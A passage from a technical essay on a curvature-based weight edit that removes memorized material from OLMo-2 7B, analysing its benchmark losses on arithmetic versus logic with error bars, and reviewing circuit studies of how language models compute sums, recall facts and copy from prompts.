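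The average over the 27 scores fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, so the model retained 95% of its original average. That is the bottom of the range that Merullo and colleagues report for logical reasoning, but the average includes tasks that depend on numbers. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) describes what each task requires. In multistep arithmetic, the model evaluates an expression that combines the four basic operations. In object counting, it reads a list of possessions, such as three pianos and two strawberries, and counts those that belong to a certain class. In navigation, it determines whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. Boolean expressions are combinations of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", and web of lies presents the same kind of problem in words.

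In the table below, the rows for logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects show averages over three sizes. The guessing rates are calculated from the number of answer options that *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) lists for each task.

| Task | Guessing (%) | Original (%) | Curvature edit (%) | BSN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | – | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
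| Object counting | – | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Navigation | 50 | 70.8 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 50 | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Web of lies | 50 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Logical deduction | 22.5 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 22.5 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 26.3 |

The curvature edit did the most harm to the three tasks that involve numbers, which together account for about three quarters of the net loss on the benchmark. On the other 24 tasks, the curvature-edited model kept 98.6% of its original average, while the BSN-edited model kept 93.7%. The contrast between arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning is therefore sharper than it appears from the benchmark average. Retention on multistep arithmetic was only 40%, far below the 66–74% that Merullo and colleagues report for mathematics.

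#### How much of this is chance

Each of these tasks is a sample of the questions that someone could have written, and another 250 questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate the size of this effect. If a model gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

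$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side. For Boolean expressions the original score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.764 \times 0.236 / 250}$, or 2.7 points, and the edited score one of 2.5 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{2.7^2 + 2.5^2}$, or about 3.7 points. The gain of 4.8 points is only 1.3 times that, which is well within what chance could produce.

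For multistep arithmetic, the same calculation gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The loss is 17.6 points, or five standard errors, which would almost never arise by chance. The object-counting loss of 22.8 points is also more than five standard errors.

Treating the scores as independent is too cautious, because the two models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out when the scores are subtracted. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. That requires the individual answers, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a rule of thumb that needs only the scores. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. For Boolean expressions that is 2.7 points, so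 a gain of 4.8 points is 1.8 standard errors, still just short of the usual threshold.

The edited model got 12 more Boolean expressions right than the original. Whether chance could explain this gain depends on how many individual answers changed. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the edit corrected 12 wrong answers and spoiled none, but a plausible one if it corrected 36 and spoiled 24. This is also the largest gain among 27 scores, and the largest of 27 random fluctuations will usually look impressive when someone picks it out afterwards. The 106% at the top of the range for logical reasoning comes from this one task, so it is not good evidence that removing memorized material improves reasoning.

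The 8.4-point loss on navigation is borderline. It is two standard errors if the scores are independent and almost three by Wang's rule. Among 27 comparisons, one or two would probably exceed two standard errors even if the edit had no effect. A loss fits the rest of the pattern, since a model can solve these problems by adding and subtracting steps, but the navigation result would not be convincing alone.

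The loss on object counting is certainly real, but BSN also caused a large loss, and the 6-point gap between the two edits is only about 1.4 standard errors. Many kinds of damage may therefore disturb counting. The model has to go through a list, decide which items belong to the class and keep a running total, and it can fail at any of these steps. Multistep arithmetic is much better evidence that the curvature edit has a specific effect, because the BSN-edited model scored 27.2% on it and the curvature-edited model scored 11.6%.

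#### Scores that had no room to fall

A high retention means little when the original model was already guessing. In the task on tracking shuffled objects, a few people swap partners or presents several times, and the model has to say who ends up with what. With seven people there are seven options, so guessing gets 14.3%. The original model scored 15.2% and the edited one 16.8%, which gives a retention of 111% on a task that neither could do. Averaged over all three sizes of this task, the original model was one point above guessing. On formal fallacies, where the model judges whether an argument is valid, the original scored 54.0%, and guessing gets 50%. On matching brackets, the model got nothing right before or after the edit.

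A model can score below the guessing rate. In the examples that Merullo and colleagues print, the model writes out its reasoning first and may not reach a usable answer. That would explain a score of 17.6% on a task about working out someone's free time, where guessing among the four options would average 25%. The leaderboard Kearns used takes the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so there is always an answer.

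For tasks with a known guessing rate, that rate should be subtracted from both scores before dividing the edited model's score by the original's. Retention on navigation is then 60% instead of 88%, so the edited model lost two fifths of its above-chance ability. The correction barely changes the conclusion about logic, as long as that conclusion excludes tasks the original model couldn't do. The original model scored about 21 points above guessing on logical deduction and 32 points above on web of lies, and the edit caused no measurable loss on either.

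Combining these two with Boolean expressions gives 1,250 questions. The original model got 721 right and the edited model got 739, so a true loss of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely. This is stronger evidence that logical reasoning survived than the Boolean score alone, and it doesn't depend on reasoning having improved.

It applies to fairly easy problems, however. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, criticize the older benchmark because most of its questions take only a few steps, guessing earns a lot of marks, and some tasks have shortcuts. In one task, the model must name the shape that a set of drawing commands produces, and the answer is a triangle whenever there are three line commands. Newer models score above 90% on the older benchmark, while OLMo-2 7B gets half the questions right. The edit may have spared short deductions that a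 mediocre reasoner can manage, but it is unknown whether it would spare long ones in a stronger model.

### Wrong sums in otherwise correct solutions

A model's score on word problems could drop because it misreads the problems, plans the solutions badly or miscalculates. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edited model miscalculates. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find how many sheep they have together. The original and edited models write the same steps in the same words, calculating 4 × 20 = 80 for Charleston and 2 × 80 = 160 for Toulouse, then setting out the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answers 260, but the edited model answers 220.

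This example shows that the edit can disrupt a calculation while leaving the reasoning before it intact. The edited model set up the problem correctly, chose the right operations and got both multiplications right. It got the final addition wrong, though the first and last digits of the sum were correct.

One example can't show how often the edited model plans a solution correctly but gets the arithmetic wrong. The researchers say other solutions differ more from the originals. Goodfire concludes from "this and similar examples" that arithmetic errors cause most of the loss on mathematics benchmarks, but gives no count. Someone could check by sorting the roughly 300 problems that make up the loss by whether the plan or the arithmetic was wrong. Another test would be to have a calculator fill in each result as the model writes its solution. If the edited model scored close to its original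 67.5% with the calculator, its planning would be intact.

The example also doesn't show why the addition failed. A missing entry in a table of sums and a damaged adding mechanism would both produce a wrong number. Adding the three numbers takes two steps, and the model's text doesn't show which step went wrong.

The benchmark scores give some indirect support to Goodfire's view, because errors in calculation accumulate. If the edit spoils 13% of all calculations, each independently of the others, a problem with three calculations comes out right 66% as often as before (0.87³ ≈ 0.66), which matches the retention on GSM8K's word problems. The expressions in the multistep task typically have seven operations, and 0.87⁷ is 0.38, close to the observed retention of 40%. The edit may therefore have damaged arithmetic equally in both tasks, with lower retention on the multistep task because it requires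 more calculations.

These figures are only an illustration, because GSM8K problems vary in length and some operations are harder than others. SimpleMath also doesn't fit the pattern. It has one calculation per question, so it should have kept 87% of its score, but it kept about 74%. Two-digit sums may be harder than the typical sum in a word problem, or the model may calculate better when the surrounding text leads up to the result. Still, the illustration shows that how much of its score a task keeps depends on the number of steps as well as the kind of ability it needs. This is a problem for Goodfire's spectrum from memorization to reasoning, which places tasks by how much they lost.

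Merullo and colleagues also give an example of the opposite effect, which they present as improved Boolean reasoning. The problem is "False or not (True) and False", which evaluates to False. The original model splits the expression in two but joins the halves with "or" instead of "and", and gets True. The edited model copies the "and" correctly and gets False. But both versions evaluate the first half, "False or not (True)", as True when it is False. This error doesn't change the edited model's answer, because anything joined to False by "and" is False. The edited model did fix one error, but its answer is right partly by luck. When a task has only two possible answers, many such cases will occur, and a score counts them the same as sound reasoning.

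### Which components each task activates

If the edit harms a task by deleting components that the task uses, those components should be active when the original model performs that task. Merullo and colleagues tested this by measuring activity inside the original model. A weight component responds more strongly the further the input extends along its input direction.

The researchers compared the responses of the 10% of components with the highest curvature and the 50% with the lowest, in the three layers that the edit changes. For each group, they calculated two sets of activation ratios. The first set divides the strength of the response to memorized passages by the strength of the response to the task, and the second uses ordinary text in place of the memorized passages.

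Memorized passages, for instance, activated the low-curvature group about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA did. If they also activated the high-curvature group 1.6 times as strongly, the reason could simply be that they produce longer vectors in these layers. A high-curvature ratio close to 1 would mean that memorized passages make greater use of low-curvature components in particular. A large gap between the two ratios therefore means that the model processes the task differently from memorized text.

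The researchers report these ratios for four tasks. SimpleMath resembled memorized text most, followed by TriviaQA, OpenBookQA with the fact supplied, and Boolean expressions. SimpleMath also activated low-curvature components disproportionately compared with ordinary text. Retention rose in the same order: about 74% on SimpleMath, 83% on TriviaQA, 101% on OpenBookQA with the fact, and 106% on Boolean expressions.

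This is a reasonable check on the edit, because the researchers' explanation would be in doubt if arithmetic had hardly used the components whose removal harmed it. But four tasks are very few for a correlation. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about once in 24 tries. The order of the last two tasks also depends on differences in retention that are within the sampling error. The result therefore shows only a contrast between two tasks that the edit harmed and two that it didn't.

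Those two pairs differ in more than their use of memory. SimpleMath prompts consist almost entirely of digits and symbols, and trivia questions are full of uncommon names. The low-curvature input directions are roughly those along which vectors from ordinary text rarely extend far. Unusual text tends to produce vectors that do extend far along them, regardless of how the model then uses those vectors. Boolean expressions also look unusual, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation, although the model's worked answers to them contain a lot of plain English.

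The ratios also measure how strongly a component responds, not how much its response affects the answer. A component may respond strongly but write to an output direction that has no influence on the answer, while one that responds weakly may determine a digit. The edit is better evidence of influence, since deleting components and seeing the score fall tests cause and effect. But it deletes a great many at once, so it shows only that some of them matter for arithmetic, and the ratios don't narrow down which.

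The ratios also don't favour any of the three explanations, because a table of sums, a compact adding mechanism and anything else the model rarely used on the text sample could all produce them. A stricter test would compare tasks with the same format, such as multistep arithmetic and Boolean expressions. Both require the model to evaluate a short bracketed expression, but the edit harmed only one of them. Even then, a difference in the ratios would show only where the arithmetic takes place. To find out how the model does it, researchers would need to follow a single sum through the network.

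## How language models do arithmetic, from circuit studies

Several research groups have looked for the circuit, or set of components, that other language models use to compute sums. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt but replace a component's activation with its value from a different prompt, then check how much the answer changes. In ablation, they set the activation to zero or to its average and check what the model can no longer do.

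If a model looks up sums in a table, some components should matter for one sum and hardly any other, whereas if it calculates, each component should matter for many sums that have something in common.

### Many rough patterns that agree on one answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models solve arithmetic problems with a general procedure or recall the answers from training. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, and gave it bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". All numbers were between 0 and 1,000, so each was a single token, and they used only problems the model got right.

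Patching in activations from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =", showed that only a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) matter. Each important head copies one of the numbers or the operation sign to the last position, where MLP layers do most of the remaining computation. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the vector at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onward. In those layers the circuit contains only MLPs, so the MLPs must write the answer.

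About 200 neurons per layer in these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough to solve the arithmetic problems when the researchers set the rest to their average activations. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations are unique to that operation.

One of these neurons responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 different subtractions have such a result, so the neuron can't be a stored answer to any one of them. For 226 − 68 = 158, it narrows the answer only to 31 numbers, which it favours equally. Suppose two hypothetical neurons also respond, a second to results ending in 8 and a third to results between 140 and 160. Among the 31 candidates, the second favours 158, 168 and 178, and the third favours only 158 of those. With support from all three neurons, 158 gets the highest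 score, although none of them is specific to that subtraction.

Other neurons respond to just one of the numbers, for instance when the first is even, and pass this information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". They found that 91% of the most important neurons fit at least one simple numerical pattern. This figure is somewhat generous, because they chose the types of pattern after looking at the neurons and required only about 60% overlap between a neuron's strongest responses and the pattern.

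Their ablation experiment is better evidence. For each pattern, they switched off the matching neurons and tested 100 problems that fit the pattern and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and by less on the others. Switching off the neurons therefore did more harm to problems that shared a numerical property, which is hard to explain if the model stores every answer separately.

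The model's mistakes don't look like missing entries in a table either. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", yet they also describe its method as a combination of many memorized rules. These statements are compatible if "memorization" in the first means storing answers. The model may well have learned a rule such as "raise the numbers from 150 to 180 when the difference is in that range" by rote, but the rule applies to subtractions the model has never seen. The lookup explanation of the curvature edit requires stored answers, so this result is evidence against that explanation, at least for Llama 3 8B.

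A model might still begin with a table and replace it later. The researchers looked for an earlier mechanism in Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. The same kinds of patterns already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage they examined, and these patterns developed gradually from there. But that stage was about a sixth of the way through training, so the model may have used a table before then.

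### Numbers on circles

Many of these patterns are periodic. For example, a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 responds to every tenth number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the same periodicity in how models represent the numbers themselves. They tested Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% of these right, and the other two about 80%.

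They approximated the vector for a number $a$ by combining nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods:

$$a, \qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The cosine and sine give a position on a circle, and the period $T$ is the number of steps in one full turn. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same position, so this circle represents the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even. Adding $a$ itself as another coordinate stretches a circle into a helix, on which 7 and 17 lie at the same angle but at different heights.

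In this form, adding a number means rotating by its angle. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 4 is at 144. Rotating another 144 degrees from 288 gives 432, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The same operation works for every pair of numbers, without a table of sums.

To test whether the models use these helices, the researchers patched the fitted approximation into GPT-J in place of the real vector for one of the numbers. Patching in the full vector from another sum raised the score of that sum's answer by 8.3 units. The helix raised it by 7.2, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix therefore preserves most of the information that the model uses to add.

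GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers in stages. Attention in layers 9–14 brings both numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix that represents the sum, and MLPs in layers 19–27 convert that helix into an answer token. Few neurons take part, since the model still completed 80% of the problems when 99% of the neurons were fixed at their average activation.

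The rotation is the weak point. A model could rotate using the identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because Llama, unlike GPT-J, has gated MLPs, which multiply the outputs of a gate matrix and an up matrix. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) adds to the doubts about Llama, since it found that a torus (a shape made from two circles) best fit the digits of a sum in GPT-J and Pythia, but a ribbon fit better in Llama.

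The heuristic and helix accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 follows a simple pattern, and it also responds to one position on a circle of last digits. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a larger mixture, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see an algorithm. This disagreement matters little for the lookup explanation, because in both accounts each important neuron contributes to a large class of sums.

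### One adder for sums, months and hours

The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model also uses for months and weekdays, is the clearest evidence of a compact mechanism. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, located it by searching each layer for a few directions that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by swapping in values from another prompt and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input. Just after it, they could no longer swap the inputs cleanly but could swap the result, so this MLP combines the two inputs.

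The researchers then swapped results between tasks. When they moved the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8, though it sometimes output 114. Across many swaps, more than 60% of the answers were the predicted sum, with or without an extra hundred, and none were months. Even when the result came from a month question that the model had answered wrongly, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of swaps. It had therefore often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

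Most of this layer's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP. To test this, the researchers switched them off, and then switched off all the MLP's neurons except these 28. The table gives accuracy for each task, with the tasks on days, months and hours limited to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged (%) | 28 neurons off (%) | Only these 28 on in layer 18's MLP (%) | Guessing (%) |
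|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The 28 neurons are not a complete adder, since the other 31 layers remained intact in both tests. Without these neurons, the model still got 24% of sums right, far more than by guessing, so other components must provide part of the answer. But removing so few neurons from one layer harms all four tasks, including those with no digits in the question, as the specialised-computation explanation predicts for damage to a shared mechanism.

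The neurons divide into groups by period, and each group works on its own part of the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the model has to add 18 and 4. The groups with periods 2, 5 and 10 need only the remainders:

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Added together | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |

The last row limits the answer to 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on. The first two rows are redundant in principle, since any number that ends in 2 is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. They help in practice because the larger circles are imprecise and neighbouring numbers lie close together on them. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse.

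Choosing 22 over 12 or 32 requires information about the rough size of the sum. A group with period 20 rules out 12 and 32, but not 2 or 42. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this problem, so the model probably gets some of that information elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mainly when both numbers were large.

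Goodfire also had to amplify the circular signals to ten times their normal size to steer the model reliably toward a chosen answer, which is why it calls its story "compelling, but incomplete." But the ablations don't depend on that amplification, and they are more relevant evidence of what happens when an edit removes part of a model.

### A memorized table with wide use

A model can also calculate with the help of a small table. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output. A feature here is a pattern of activity that the researchers can interpret, and it usually involves many neurons. The model works on the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the result at around 92. The other uses the table to get the result's last digit, 5, from the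 last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together they give 95.

The second path uses a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. This feature acts as one entry in a memorized table of single-digit sums. A full table needs only 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the digits doesn't matter, compared with 8,100 for all sums of two two-digit numbers.

The same entry, the feature for 6 + 9, is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 = 18 does. The feature was also active in a table of costs and in a list of astronomical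 measurements, where the model had to work out the minute an observation would end.

Attribution graphs are approximate because they replace the model's MLPs with more interpretable components, which reproduce the model's most likely output only about half the time. But the change from 1995 to 1998 is a direct test of the feature's effect. The feature is a good example of information that the model has memorized but also applies to new problems.

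This complicates the idea that models do arithmetic by lookup. A person who adds by columns has memorized that 6 + 9 is 15 but hasn't memorized the answer to 36 + 59. Goodfire's comparison with people who know their multiplication tables is reasonable if it means that the model stores a small table of sums like 6 + 9, but much less so if it means that the model stores the answer to each problem. Deleting the entry for 6 + 9 would harm 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and the year in the citation, regardless of how often each appeared in training.

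### How sums go wrong

Looking at a model's errors is another way to tell whether it has lost a stored answer or made a mistake in calculating. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to work out the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. Most of its errors were off by one, as they would be if it had got the carry wrong.

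In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with a random error, whose standard deviation they put at about 0.05, and then rounds down. A true value of 1.51 will therefore almost always give the correct carry, but if the true value is 1.98, the estimate will exceed 2 about a third of the time, making the hundreds digit one too high. The model's wrong answers did cluster where the true value was near a whole number, as expected under this account.

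Most of the model's wrong digits came from an imprecise carry, while the rest of the calculation was usually right. The researchers trained a probe to read the sum of the current column from the model's final layer, then added the true carry and used the result as the answer digit. This raised accuracy from 86% to 96%. When they instead combined the true column sum with the carry read from the model, accuracy was only 90.5%.

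Larger models have made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. In most errors, the model either misaligned the columns or got a borderline carry wrong, where the digits in a column added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake explained 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carry errors looked largely independent, so a sum with $n$ borderline carries comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each one wrong.

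This looks more like a procedure that sometimes fails at a step than a table with missing entries. But it is weak evidence about how models do the two-digit sums in SimpleMath, because a model could easily store a table of those.

Multiplication may work differently. *Close enough?* (2026) applies the carry account to products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B and reports that it fits the errors worse than a constant error rate, although accuracy mostly fell as problems required more carrying. In one column, wrong digits were 12.7 times as likely to be an even distance from the correct digit as an odd one. This suggests that the model often determined whether the digit was odd or even without determining the digit itself, as one would expect if it computed parity separately.

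The sheep problem, in which the edited OLMo-2 answered 220 instead of 260, can be read in a similar way. The answer is off by 40, so it has the correct remainder for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 but not for 50 or 100. One error could easily fit this pattern by chance, but sorting a few hundred of the edited model's wrong sums by the size of the error could help show whether the edit damaged a calculation or removed stored answers. A damaged calculation should produce many systematic errors, such as answers off by one or by a multiple of 10. If the model had lost stored answers and was guessing, the errors should be less regular.

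### Fragile arithmetic without stored answers

Removing 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in one MLP, cut Llama's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Those neurons can't have stored the answers, because the model uses the same 28 for 10,000 sums and for problems involving days, months and hours. A large loss after a small deletion shows that a task depends on few components, but not whether they store answers or calculate them.

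A mechanism can therefore use few neurons, solve a wide range of problems, and still handle single digits partly like a lookup table. Damaging such a mechanism would lower arithmetic scores, as would losing many stored sums, so lower scores alone can't support the explanation that the model looks up memorized answers.

The circuit studies do not rule out stored answers altogether. They mostly report averages over many problems, which could hide a few very common sums, such as 2 + 2, that the model has memorized. How much a sum's frequency in the training data matters is a separate empirical question.

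Reuse also complicates the specialised-computation explanation. If a model uses the same adder for dates, times, tables and citations, the adder is active much more often than explicit sums appear in text. Its average curvature should then be higher than that of a component used only for sums, which would partly protect it from the edit. The adder may still be used too rarely to stay above the cutoff, or the edit may have damaged something more specific to written arithmetic, such as the step that turns an internal sum into digits. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because of where the edited layers are in the model.

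### From the Llama circuits to OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the same number as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 28 addition neurons are in layer 18, well before layer 23. In Llama 3 8B, layers 23–25 are among the layers from 16 onward whose MLPs together raise the score of the correct number. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the equivalent layers are roughly 20–22, where the model has already computed the sum and is converting it into an answer.

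If OLMo-2 has a similar layout, the edit did not change its main adder but damaged a later stage. The edited model would then still compute the sum correctly internally but sometimes fail to convert it into the right token, much as Llama 3.1 8B often computed the right sum for a question about months and then gave the wrong month. On the heuristic account, the edit would have weakened some of the neurons that support the right answer and left those in other layers unchanged. Either account would explain why the edited model still got about three quarters of its two-digit sums right, but many other kinds of partial damage would explain it too.

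The edit might also especially disrupt neurons that combine two numbers, because it changed both the gate and up matrices. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama worked with hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input through the gate matrix and the other through the up matrix. The model then multiplies the two readings, so an error in either changes the result. But on plain sums, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both matrices.

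The circuit studies described here did not examine OLMo-2, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that their mechanism exists outside Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect a model's method to depend on its size and on how it splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J both represent numbers on circles, but they seem to use those circles differently.

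Researchers could settle part of the question by training a probe to read the sum from the vectors entering layer 23. The edit changes nothing before that layer, so for the same prompt these vectors are identical in the original and edited models. If the probe succeeds on problems that the edited model gets wrong, the model has already computed the answer by that layer, and the edit must interfere with a later step. If the sum becomes readable only in layers 23–25, the edit may have damaged the calculation itself or a store of answers, and researchers would have to look inside those layers to tell which.

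## How models recall a fact and how they read one from the prompt

Unlike a sum, the composer of an opera can't be worked out from the question alone. To answer "Who composed the opera *Peter Grimes*?", a model has to get the name Benjamin Britten either from its weights or from a passage in the prompt. On TriviaQA, the curvature edit harmed recall from the weights more than reading from a passage. This may be because of the curvature of the deleted components, or just because the edit changed MLP layers and left attention alone.

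### Recall from the weights

The idea that MLP layers store facts goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), in which Mor Geva and colleagues compared each neuron to a memory entry. The weights leading into the neuron are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and the weights leading out are a value that makes certain next words more likely.

Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the layers involved in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original activity piece by piece. Restoring the MLP outputs of the middle layers at the last token of the name often brought the answer back. In 2023, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions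 and described recall as a sequence of steps. For the opera, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Attention in the early layers brings "Peter" to the position of "Grimes", since neither word identifies the opera alone.
2. MLP layers at that position add information associated with the full name, such as "opera", "English" and "Britten".
3. Attention brings the word "composed" to the last position, and later attention heads pick out the attribute that fits it.
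4. The remaining layers raise the score of "Benjamin", the first word of the answer.

This account does not easily explain why the edit harmed fact recall. The edit changed nothing before the MLP in layer 23 of 32, and by then the model should have finished most of the second step. Either OLMo-2 stores facts later than the models in those studies, or the late layers contribute something missing from the four steps.

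### Several neurons for each fact

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support to the second possibility. The researchers examined what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output, then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a fact has no single entry that an edit could delete. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, and the researchers conclude that the model recalls it through several paths that a person can interpret.

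One of their examples is a neuron very late in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in layer 28, that contributes to two unrelated facts with the same answer. It promotes "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers can add to the score of the same answer. If OLMo-2 works this way, the edit could have removed only some of the support for "Benjamin". The edited model would then fail only on facts that no longer had enough support, which would explain why it lost some facts but kept most of them.

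The edit changes these contributions in a particular way. In a gated MLP, the kind that OLMo-2 and Llama use, the output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\sum_k \text{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(p_k \cdot x)\; d_k$$

where $g_k$ and $p_k$ are the weights of neuron $k$ in the gate and up matrices, and $d_k$ is its column of the down matrix. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is active, and the up matrix determines whether it adds $d_k$ or subtracts it. The John neuron works by subtraction. When its gate is open, its up reading is negative, and subtracting its vector makes "John" more likely.

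Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices, so every $d_k$ stayed the same. In the terms of the 2021 paper, they damaged the keys and left the values intact. The vector that lets a neuron add "Britten" is still in the down matrix, but the neuron may no longer respond to *Peter Grimes*.

Damage to both matrices also compounds. Suppose a neuron like the John neuron has a gate reading of 3 and an up reading of −2, which gives an activation of about −5.7. If the edit halves the up reading alone, the activation falls to half its former size. If it halves both readings, the activation is only about −1.2, a fifth of what it was. (These readings are invented.)

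Strong activations like these matter most. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model from Alibaba, processed text. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. A neuron that matters only on a small share of tokens adds little to average curvature, especially if those tokens are the names of particular operas. However, each component that the edit deletes has an output direction that combines many neurons, so deleting it slightly changes the readings of all of them.

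### Copying from the prompt

Now suppose the prompt also contains the sentence "*Peter Grimes* is an opera in three acts by Benjamin Britten." The model doesn't need to have stored the composer's name. An attention head at the last position can give a high weight to "Benjamin" in that sentence, because the vector at "Benjamin" includes information from the surrounding words that matches the question. The head then copies the name to the last position.

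After the model has written "Benjamin", it can get the surname by a simpler method. An attention head in an earlier layer has already marked each position in the passage with the token before it, so the position of "Britten" is marked with "Benjamin". A later head, called an induction head, attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This works equally well for invented names, because it depends only on where the token occurred before.

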